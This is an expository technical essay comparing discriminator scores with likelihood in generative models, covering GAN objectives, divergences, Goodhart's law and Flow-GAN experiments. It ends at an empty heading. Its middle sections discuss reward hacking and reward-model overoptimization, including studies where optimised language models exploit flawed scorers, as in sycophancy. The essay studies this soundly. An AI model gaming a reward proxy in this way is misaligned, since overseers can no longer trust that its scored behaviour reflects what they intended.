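# Discriminator Scores and Likelihood: What Fooling a Discriminator Does and Does Not Show About a Generative Model

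## What do a discriminator score and a likelihood measure?

A generative model, or generator, is a computer program that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as sentences, photographs or protein sequences, after training on a collection of real ones. The usual theory assumes that the real examples came from a data distribution, p, which gives every possible example a probability. We can't observe p directly, so the collection is the only evidence of it. The generator has its own distribution, q, and training adjusts the generator's parameters to bring q close to p.

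"Close" has more than one definition. Likelihood training raises the probability that q assigns to the real examples. Adversarial training adds a second model, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated examples from real ones. The generator is then adjusted until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

Likelihood training requires a generator whose q(x) can be computed or usefully bounded for a given example x, while adversarial training requires only samples. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) treats estimating probabilities and producing samples as separate tasks. Language models can do both, but the generator in an adversarial pair usually only produces samples, and there is no efficient way to compute their probabilities.

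### Likelihood and log loss

The likelihood of a data set is the product of the probabilities that q assigns to its examples. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) explains that it is easier to work with a sum of logarithms, because products of many small numbers underflow on a computer. The log loss is the average of −log q(x) over real examples, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. Because probabilities must add up to one, training that raises q at the observed examples lowers it somewhere else.

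A language model computes q one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Minimising the next-token loss therefore maximises the likelihood of whole documents, as Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*.

Log loss splits into a part that training can reduce and a part that it cannot. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the average gives

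log loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)).

The term −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the data, H(p), which depends only on how unpredictable the data are. The remaining term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p||q), the extra loss from using q when the data come from p. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics paper that trains models on next-token loss, treats the entropy as the irreducible loss and KL as the excess above it. Nobody knows H(p) for real text, so a single log loss is not enough to determine how far q is from p. When two models are compared on the same data, the entropy cancels, so the difference in their log loss equals the difference in their KL.

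KL is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. It is also asymmetric because it averages over real data. Each kind of example therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs, and KL is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that does occur. Implausible output raises KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from real examples.

Suppose a source emits A, B or C with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a generator emits them with equal probabilities q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the generator's log loss is ln 3, or 1.099, and the entropy of the source is 0.898. The difference, 0.201 nats, is KL(p||q). A contributes 0.353 to it, while B and C subtract 0.032 and 0.120. The generator overproduces B and C, so its log loss on them is lower than p's, but its higher log loss on A outweighs this.

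### The adversarial objective

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator network G turns random noise z into an example G(z). A discriminator network D takes an example and estimates the probability that it is real. The discriminator is an ordinary classifier, trained on batches of real examples labeled 1 and generated examples labeled 0.

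Writing E_p for an average over real examples and E_q for an average over generated ones, the objective is

V(D, G) = E_p log D(x) + E_q log (1 − D(x)).

Training alternates between discriminator updates, which increase V, and generator updates, which decrease it, with some number of discriminator steps for each generator step (one, in the 2014 experiments). Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated examples with near certainty, and log (1 − D) is then so flat that the generator gets almost no gradient from it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, a form in which the discriminator's output works as a reward. This change keeps the same fixed point and gives the generator a much stronger gradient at the start.

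What would that reward measure if the discriminator were perfect? Hold the generator fixed and look at a single example x. It contributes p(x) log y + q(x) log (1 − y) to V, where y is the discriminator's output there. An unlimited discriminator can choose y separately for every x. Setting the derivative p(x)/y − q(x)/(1 − y) to zero gives

best D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

| Outcome | p | q | p/q | Best discriminator output |
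|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 1.8 | 0.643 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.474 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.231 |

An ideal discriminator's score depends only on the ratio p/q, which compares how common an example is in the data with how common it is in the generator's output. So even an ideal score does not measure how probable the example is. An everyday sentence and a very rare one get the same score if the generator underproduces both by the same factor. The score also changes whenever q changes during training, and once q = p, every example scores one half.

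Putting the best discriminator back into V shows what the generator is then minimising. Let m = (p + q)/2 be an equal mixture of the two distributions. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and likewise for q, so each of the two averages yields a −log 2 and a KL divergence:

V = −log 4 + KL(p||m) + KL(q||m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

Here JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the two KL divergences to the mixture. It is zero only at q = p, so the minimum of V is −log 4, about −1.386. In the three-outcome case, JSD is 0.053 nats and V is −1.281.

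Unlike KL, JSD is bounded. The mixture m always contains half of p, so the ratio p/m can never exceed 2, and JSD can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. If a generator never produces some kind of real example, this adds a small, bounded amount to JSD, in proportion to how common that kind is, but it makes KL infinite.

### Advantage and total variation distance

Theorists usually score a discriminator more simply. *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai) uses a function f that gives each example a number from 0 to 1, with high values now meaning "generated". The advantage of f is its average on generated examples minus its average on real ones. If a fair coin decides whether the example comes from p or from q, the accuracy of f is one half plus half the advantage. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect detector has an advantage of 1.

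With no limit on f, the best choice is to output 1 exactly where q(x) > p(x). The advantage of this rule is the total variation distance, which equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|. In the running example, the rule flags B and C. It catches two thirds of the generated outcomes and wrongly flags 0.4 of the real ones, so the total variation distance is 0.267 and the accuracy is 63.3 per cent, the highest any test can achieve from a single draw.

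Pinsker's inequality ties this quantity to log loss:

total variation ≤ √(KL(p||q)/2).

For the example, the bound is √(0.201/2) = 0.317, and the true value is 0.267. The inequality shows that good likelihood limits the advantage of every discriminator. If the excess log loss is 0.02 nats, no discriminator has an advantage above 0.1, or an accuracy above 55 per cent. The bound loosens fairly quickly as KL grows. At 2 nats it reaches 1, and the advantage is at most 1 for any pair of distributions.

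Total variation puts no general upper bound on KL. A generator with q = (0.65, 0.35, 0) never emits C. Its total variation from the data is 0.1, compared with 0.267 for the uniform generator, so the best unrestricted discriminator has a much smaller advantage against it, but its KL is infinite. If the generator instead emits C one time in a million, total variation is still about 0.1 and KL is 1.06 nats, five times what it was for the uniform generator. C makes up a tenth of the data, so its absence can add at most 0.1 to the discriminator's advantage. Log loss also depends on how small q(C) is, and −log q(C) has no upper bound. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) states the general result that for every positive total variation, however small, some pair of distributions has infinite KL.

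*On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Sason, 2015) proves a reverse bound for a finite set of outcomes: KL is at most log(1 + 2TV²/q_min), where TV is total variation and q_min is the smallest probability that q gives to any outcome, which must be above zero. (Sason's formula looks different because his total variation is twice the one used here.) For the uniform generator the bound is 0.355 nats, not far above the true KL of 0.201. But the bound grows without limit as q_min shrinks, and q_min is very small for a model that spreads its probability over all possible paragraphs.

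### Restricted discriminators and Wasserstein training

Total variation and the formula p/(p + q) both assume a discriminator that can output any value at any input. A real discriminator is limited to some class F, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The largest advantage within F is an integral probability metric, which *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) defines as the largest value of |E_p f(x) − E_q f(x)| over all f in F.

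If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is total variation. A smaller class can't give a larger value. For example, a discriminator that can only tell B from not-B has an advantage of 0.033 against the uniform generator, and would have none against a generator that got the frequency of B right but swapped those of A and C. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also compared these metrics with the family of divergences that includes KL, and found that total variation is the only non-trivial member of both families. So no discriminator class turns the largest advantage into KL.

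Wasserstein training fits the same definition, but its functions can take values outside the range from 0 to 1. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) starts from the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape q, pictured as a heap of earth, into p. Work here means the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. By a classical duality theorem, the earth mover's distance equals the largest difference E_p f(x) − E_q f(x) over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. A network called a critic replaces the discriminator and approximates the f that gives the largest difference.

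If A, B and C sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a critic that outputs the position averages 1 on generated outcomes and 0.5 on real ones. Reversing the critic's sign makes it score real outcomes higher by 0.5 on average, the largest gap any 1-Lipschitz critic can achieve. That gap equals the amount of surplus probability moved from B and C to A, multiplied by the distance it travels. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the critic roughly Lipschitz by clamping its weights to a narrow range after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. Clamping recovers the Wasserstein distance only up to an unknown factor, and only as well as the network can approximate the best critic.

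Arjovsky and colleagues show why they want a different distance with an example in which p is uniform on a vertical line segment and q is uniform on a parallel segment a distance θ away. The segments do not overlap for any nonzero θ, so total variation is 1, JSD is log 2 and KL is infinite however close they are. None of these values indicates how to improve the generator. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it falls as the segments get closer, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, on a bounded space, if KL goes to zero then so do total variation and JSD, and if those go to zero then so does the Wasserstein distance. The last implication does not reverse, because as θ shrinks toward zero in the example, a critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance falls steadily while total variation and JSD stay fixed and KL stays infinite.

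### The ideal case

None of these differences affects the final answer if the generator can represent p, the data are unlimited, and the discriminator is unrestricted and always at its optimum. KL and JSD are both zero only at q = p, so log loss and the adversarial objective have the same single best solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard description of the equilibrium, in which the generated distribution matches the data and the discriminator outputs one half. One could even use a perfect discriminator for likelihood training, because D/(1 − D) then equals p/q, and Goodfellow gives a generator loss built from that ratio which minimises KL(p||q) instead of JSD.

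If the generator cannot represent p, the objectives favour different models, even when every other condition holds. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to data that came from several clusters. Minimising KL produced a wide Gaussian that covered all the data and much of the empty space around it. Minimising JSD produced one that fitted a single cluster and ignored the others. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which the ages of everyone alive are modelled as uniform between 0 and some maximum. Maximising likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person at the time, because any lower value gives that person probability zero. About 17 per cent of the people this model generates are 100 or older, which a discriminator would spot immediately. A lower maximum would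 fool it better.

Limited data and imperfect optimisation cause trouble for both adversarial and likelihood-based training, but only adversarial training also depends on the quality of a discriminator. The discriminator comes from a limited class of functions, so it can miss real differences between the data and the generated samples. Goodfellow notes that it can also overfit or underfit, like any classifier trained on finite samples. It lags behind the generator as well, because training it to completion at every step would take too much computation. A generator trained to raise such a discriminator's score is optimising a proxy, and so is exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

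In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for training that adjusts the distribution q directly, where the problem is convex, but real training adjusts the weights of a network that can express only some distributions. They acknowledged that in practice "the proofs do not apply", and justified using neural networks anyway by how well such networks perform.

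## How can the score keep rising while the likelihood falls?

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Machine-learning researchers now apply Goodhart's law to any proxy that stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

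In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise values, so the goal improves by less than the proxy does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the observed range, but optimisation moves the system out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy changes the system that tied it to the goal. Building many windmills in a windy place slows the wind there, even if the original wind measurements were perfect. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In the usual story, colonial officials in India paid a reward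 for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

If the goal is for a generative model's distribution q to match p, and the proxy is the discriminator's score, then KL(p||q), the excess log loss, measures how far the model is from the goal. As with the windmills, the score can rise while KL increases, even if the discriminator makes no mistakes.

### Pushing too hard on a perfect discriminator

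Suppose a developer trains a perfect discriminator to tell samples of a model q0 from real data, and then freezes it. For each example, its output D satisfies D/(1 − D) = p/q0, where p is the distribution of the real data. The developer can then use log(p/q0) as a score, which is positive for samples that q0 produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same score, up to a constant for each prompt, for a discriminator that compares a teacher language model's responses with a student's.

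The developer now trains a new model q to maximise

E_q log(p/q0) − β KL(q||q0).

The first term is the mean score of the generated outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from q0, which developers commonly add when they fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, and β sets its strength. To find the best q, write r for the score and put both terms under one sum:

Σ q r − β Σ q log(q/q0) = −β Σ q log( q / (q0 e^(r/β)) ).

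The values q0 e^(r/β) do not generally add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution q*, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(q||q*).

Only the KL term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at q = q*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for rewards in general. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the result as an update of beliefs, with q0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Here r is log(p/q0), so the optimum is

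q ∝ q0 (p/q0)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the q0 terms cancel and the optimum is exactly p. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) bases a fine-tuning method for image generators on this fact. A larger β stops the model part of the way from q0 to p, while a smaller β moves it past p, so that it overproduces whatever q0 underproduced.

The three-outcome source from earlier, with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a uniform q0, shows the effect. The scores of A, B and C are 0.588, −0.105 and −1.204.

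| β | Optimal q for A, B, C | Mean score | KL(p\|\|q), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.940, 0.059, 0.0007 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.59 | infinite |

The mean score rises all the way down the table, while KL falls to zero and then climbs. The model's log loss is still better than q0's at β = 0.5, but it is worse than q0's below about β = 0.43. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and the model emits only A, the outcome with the highest ratio p/q0. A is also the most common outcome here, but a rare outcome could have the highest ratio instead. If the data contained a fourth outcome one time in a million, and q0 produced it one time in ten million, its ratio of 10 would exceed A's 1.8 and the unpenalised model would produce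 only that outcome.

As 1/β grows, KL(p||q) changes at a rate equal to the mean score of generated outputs minus the mean score of real ones, with the same frozen discriminator scoring both. Raising 1/β therefore improves the likelihood until generated outputs score as high as real data on average, and harms it beyond that point. In the table, real data have a mean score of 0.20, which the model's outputs reach at exactly β = 1. The rule holds for any frozen score, accurate or not, provided that training reaches the optimum for each β. Generated outputs that score higher than real ones on average are therefore a warning sign, which a developer can check for without computing likelihoods.

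### Errors in the discriminator

A real discriminator's score is log(p/q0) + e(x), where e(x) is its error on example x. Putting this into the formula at β = 1 gives an optimum proportional to p(x) exp(e(x)), so the error multiplies each output's probability under p by exp(e(x)) before normalization.

Suppose the discriminator's score is correct except on one odd kind of output, which makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and scores 5 nats too high. Since e^5 is about 148, training raises the weight of these outputs from 0.001 to 0.148, and the weight of everything else stays at 0.999. After rescaling, the odd outputs make up 0.148/1.147, or about 13 per cent, of what the model generates. If q0 already matched the data, the mean score rises from 0.005 to 0.65 and KL rises from zero to 0.13 nats. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e^10, about 22,000, and the odd outputs make up 96 per cent of what the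 model generates.

Ordinary discriminator training does little to remove such an error, because when q0 equals the data distribution, the error adds less than 0.002 nats to a classification loss of 0.69. An error in the opposite direction does much less harm. If the discriminator underrates the same outputs by 5 nats, the generator almost stops producing them, but KL rises by only 0.004 nats.

The damage depends on how large the errors get among the highest-scoring outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a mild case in which the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed. The expected true value then always rises with the proxy, by a fixed fraction of the proxy's increase. That fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is one half when the variances are equal.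 But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the top proxy values.

I know of no general reason to expect a neural network's errors to be mild, and a low classification loss does not show that they are.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* points out that a discriminator can separate real from generated images by an irrelevant artifact, and so classify well while estimating the density ratio p/q0 badly. The paper's method therefore restricts the discriminator to features from a pretrained network.

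Penalizing distance from the starting model gives some protection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies Pinsker's inequality to a scorer whose errors all lie in an interval of width W. Moving a KL distance d from the starting model can then raise the average error by at most W√(d/2). In the 5-nat example, d is 0.51 nats, so the bound is 2.5 nats, and the actual rise is 0.64 nats. The bound is not useful if the errors have no known limit.

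### Over-optimised reward models

Most measurements of this effect come from reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to raise the score the reward model gives it. The algebra is the same as for a discriminator, except that the score estimates human preference instead of p/q0.

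Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, so they could measure the true reward at every stage. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, and then optimised language models against the proxies. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They found that the gold score followed d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial model. It followed d(a − bd) under best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the responses away from those the proxy was trained on. In their setting, a KL penalty did no better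 than stopping early.

The gold score, or true reward, does not always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, but it never turns more than once. Wahi computes an example with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimization pressure increases. When the largest error is on the most common output, the true reward declines from the start, so even small departures from the initial model can lower it.

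Two papers from autumn 2026 examine how much feedback a developer needs to optimise safely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance allowed. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation, though a plain log M fitted almost as well in some tests. The useful distance grows with log M, so 500 times as much data extends it by only about 6 nats.

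Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study which outputs people should label. Developers often label ordinary samples from the current model, which seldom include the rare outputs that the scorer overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from the model produced by optimising against the flawed scorer, giving extra weight to its less probable outputs. Their simplified theoretical model can be applied to a case where 100 bad outputs share 0.1 per cent of the initial model's probability. For 95 per cent confidence, their bounds give about 1,500 labels with this method. With ordinary sampling, even 70,000 labels would probably miss enough bad outputs for strong optimisation to find the missed ones. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, reward hacking persisted when the scorer was corrected with ordinary samples, but the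 new method reduced it.

### Rare cases that the generator leaves out

A generator can also lose likelihood by omission, at almost no cost in score. Suppose that 1 per cent of the data falls in some set S, and that q gives S a total probability of one in a billion but otherwise keeps the proportions of the data. The best possible discriminator labels everything in S as real and everything else as generated. It is right about practically all the generated examples and 1 per cent of the real ones, so its accuracy is 50.5 per cent. Meanwhile

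KL(p||q) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats.

Each further thousandfold cut in q's share of S adds 0.07 nats to the KL divergence, without limit, while the discriminator's accuracy stays at 50.5 per cent. Shares far below one in a billion are quite possible for text, because the errors at each token multiply. If q gives every token of a 50-token passage about a seventh of its correct probability, the passage's probability is too low by a factor of e^100. If q did this to all of S, the KL divergence would be about 1 nat. Even if q omits S entirely, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.0035 nats.

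An ideal discriminator gives outputs in S a very high score, log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 16 nats. But the generator receives scores only for the outputs it produces, and it would need about a billion samples to produce one from S. All its other outputs get the same score of −0.01, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. If q assigns S a probability of exactly zero, even the ideal update at β = 1 fails, because it multiplies q's existing probabilities and zero stays zero. An image generator has a slightly better chance, since the discriminator's gradient can pull its outputs towards S if they are already close.

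Likelihood training has no such difficulty finding S, because its examples come from the data. One in every hundred belongs to S, and each of these adds a large loss until q assigns it more probability.

### What retraining the discriminator repairs

Adversarial training normally updates the discriminator alongside the generator, which prevents much of the overshooting. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a language model learns to tell human responses from those of its previous version. The method's ideal update is the formula derived above, with the previous version as q0. Apart from a rescaling constant, each round of this update multiplies log(q/p) by 1 − 1/β.

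At β = 2, this halves the logarithmic gap every round. When β is between 0.5 and 1, the model overshoots, but by less each time. At 0.5, the uniform generator in the running example moves to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), returns to uniform in the next round, and keeps alternating between the two. Below 0.5, the overshoot grows each round. In ordinary adversarial training, the generator takes only a small step between discriminator updates, which works like a large β.

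Retraining the discriminator also corrects many of its errors, because an error becomes easier to detect when the generator exploits it. Once the odd outputs in the 5-nat example make up 13 per cent of generated examples, they are about 130 times as common as in the data, and a rule that flags only those outputs has an advantage of 0.128. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares frozen and retrained discriminators by training a student language model to imitate a teacher. With a frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the score after about 300 steps and produced responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's patterns. With a discriminator that trained alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

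Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted formula that covering the same total distance d in k stages, with a fresh reward model at each, raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. The coefficient a does not change, so the losses from regressional Goodhart remain. They did not test this extrapolation, which assumes the coefficients stay constant between stages.

Retraining the discriminator has its own problems. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that a constantly changing reward destabilises optimisation. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists mode cycling, in which the generator moves from one kind of output to another, and forgetting, in which the discriminator can no longer catch old faults. Its remedy is to train the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older generated samples. Retraining cannot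 fix some errors, because no function in the discriminator's class would correct them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

A new discriminator does little to correct the omission of rare cases. It has the same 50.5 per cent ceiling as the old one, and it still gives the same score to every sample the generator produces. Estimating the score more accurately inside S doesn't help while the generator produces no samples there.

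### Likelihood is a proxy too

Calling this "Goodhart" assumes that the goal is for q to match p, in which case KL is a fair measure of failure. But designers usually want something else, such as useful answers or convincing pictures, and likelihood is only an imperfect proxy for those. A rising score and a falling likelihood show that two proxies disagree, but not which one has drifted from what the designer wants.

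In the running example, the model at β = 0.5 emits C about 2 per cent of the time instead of 10. The designer may well prefer this model to a perfect copy of the data if C is a typing error, but the same change is a serious fault if C is a symptom that one patient in ten reports. Developers who train on human preferences intend to move away from p, so for them a loss of likelihood isn't by itself evidence of failure. Gao and colleagues therefore judged their models by the gold score.

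Goodhart's law can also apply to likelihood. A model can keep raising the probability of its training examples while giving lower and lower probability to new ones. This is overfitting, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* counts as an instance of the law.

Even with q = p as the goal, the term "Goodhart effect" fits some of the failures better than others. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as a collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal caused by optimisation. Overshooting and the amplification of errors both meet that definition. The omission of rare cases fits less well, because the discriminator's accuracy was never sensitive, before or after training, to whether q gives S a probability of one in a billion or zero.

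## What happens when the same image model is trained both ways?

The examples so far used distributions small enough to write down. Testing their conclusions on real images requires training a generator against a discriminator and then computing the probability the generator gives to real images. An ordinary GAN doesn't provide a way to compute that probability.

A typical GAN for small images turns about a hundred random numbers into 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Its outputs lie on a surface of at most about a hundred dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and this surface has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A real image almost never falls exactly on that surface, so its density under the model is zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the outputs would give every image some density, but that density is an integral over all the random inputs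 that could produce the image, which is impractical to compute exactly for a deep network.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a generator built so that its density is computable. It takes as many random numbers as the image has pixel values, and every layer is invertible, so each image x comes from exactly one noise vector z = G⁻¹(x). The change-of-variables formula then gives

log q(x) = log π(z) + log |det ∂G⁻¹(x)/∂x|,

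where π is the density of the noise, usually a Gaussian. The determinant measures how much G⁻¹ stretches or shrinks volume around x. If G simply doubles a single number, its outputs spread over twice the length, so the density halves and its logarithm falls by one bit.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary 3,072 × 3,072 matrix is slow, so designers use layers whose matrix is triangular, which makes the determinant the product of the diagonal entries. Real NVP, a flow design from 2016, splits the values into two groups. It leaves the first group unchanged, then scales and shifts the second by amounts that a neural network computes from the first. Inverting the layer means recomputing those amounts and reversing the shift and scaling. The older NICE design only shifts, apart from one scaling layer at the end.

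Pixel intensities are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a density model could get an arbitrarily good score by concentrating its density on those values. Researchers prevent this by adding uniform noise, one intensity level wide, to every pixel value. They usually report the loss in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ q(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower is better, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all intensities scores 8.

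### Flow-GAN

In 2017 two groups used flows to train the same generator architecture both ways. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, used Real NVP on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and NICE on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained each network by likelihood, by Wasserstein training with a critic (WGAN), and by a hybrid in which the generator minimises

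V(G, D) − λ E_p log q(x).

Here V is the adversarial objective. Setting λ to zero gives pure adversarial training, and a very large λ gives likelihood training. The experiments used λ = 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

The measure of sample quality was the Inception score for CIFAR-10 and the MODE score for MNIST. To compute the Inception score, a pretrained classifier labels each generated image. The score is high if the classifier labels individual images confidently and gives different images different labels. The MODE score also accounts for the true label frequencies.

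| Data and training | Sample score (higher is better) | Exact test loss (lower is better) | Kernel density estimate of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.82 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 | 8.28 |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 | 7.79 |
| MNIST, likelihood | 7.42 | −3,334.6 | −159.9 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 9.24 | −1,604.1 | 486.3 |
| MNIST, hybrid | 9.37 | −3,343.0 | −63.5 |

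On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave twice the Inception score of likelihood training, but its loss was 4.99 bits per dimension higher, or about 15,300 extra bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. Its loss was even higher than the 8 bits per dimension of a model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible images. The hybrid's loss was about 2,100 bits per image higher than that of likelihood training, and its Inception score fell between the other two.

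For MNIST, the paper's text gives the unit as nats, but its table caption says bits per dimension. The unit must be nats per image, because no model can average below −8 bits per dimension on 8-bit pixels rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The adversarial model's log-likelihood was therefore about 2,500 bits per image worse than the likelihood-trained model's, or 3.2 bits per pixel. The hybrid beat both pure methods on both measures, so the two objectives do not always conflict, though its log-likelihood was only 8 nats better than that of the likelihood-trained model.

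During likelihood training, the validation loss dropped within a few iterations and the sample score rose gradually. During adversarial training, the critic's loss fell and the sample score rose, but the log loss on real images climbed almost throughout. On CIFAR-10 it climbed so steeply that Grover and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale. The previous section derived this pattern, and here it appears in a real network with a continually retrained critic. The figure of 15,300 bits may be an underestimate. The table pairs the best sample score with the test loss of the best cross-validated model. If Grover and colleagues chose that model by validation loss, it probably comes from early in training, before the samples were at their best.

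Kernel density estimation would have hidden most of this. The method places a small Gaussian on each of several thousand generated samples and averages the Gaussians. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in their original GAN paper because it requires only samples. On CIFAR-10, it shrinks the gap between likelihood and adversarial training from 5 bits to 0.5 and wrongly ranks the hybrid ahead of the likelihood-trained model.

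The Inception score has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't compare generated images with real ones, so a generator that repeatedly produced one clear picture per class would score very well. Grover and colleagues showed how easy it is to score well, using a baseline that puts an identical Gaussian on every training image. With narrow Gaussians, this model produces near-copies of the training images and gets excellent scores but a poor validation loss. With somewhat wider ones, it beat the adversarial model's best sample score and its best likelihood at the same time, on both data sets. A model that does little more than store the training images can therefore beat an adversarial model on both measures, at least when the adversarial model is weak.

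The adversarial generator's log loss was practically the same on training and validation images, so Grover and colleagues did not think it had also stored its training images. A memorising model should have a lower loss on the images it has seen.

### An independent critic

Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar experiment in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017). They trained Real NVPs of three depths on 32 × 32 photographs of celebrities' faces and on MNIST. The WGAN samples were more coherent as whole faces. This was true even for the shallowest network, which produced only locally coherent patches after likelihood training. But the log loss again rose above 8 bits per dimension as adversarial training continued. Training with the original Jensen-Shannon objective also gave near-infinite losses, so the problem isn't specific to WGAN.

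Danihelka and colleagues then trained a second critic to tell validation images from generated ones. They used it only for evaluation, so the generator never received its gradients. This critic ranked the likelihood-trained networks correctly, with the deepest closest to the data. By the same measure, the shallowest and deepest WGAN generators were about equally far from the validation set. Both had been trained against the same critic architecture, and the researchers concluded that the critic heavily influences how good the generator gets.

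For both training methods, the independent critic also put the generated images closer to the training set than to the test set, which is overfitting. The log loss had shown no sign of this for the WGAN, since the training and validation curves overlapped there too. A modest preference for the training images is easy to miss when a model's loss on every real image is enormous. This weakens the argument against memorisation in *Flow-GAN*, although outright copying still looks unlikely.

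### How much of the gap comes from a thin surface?

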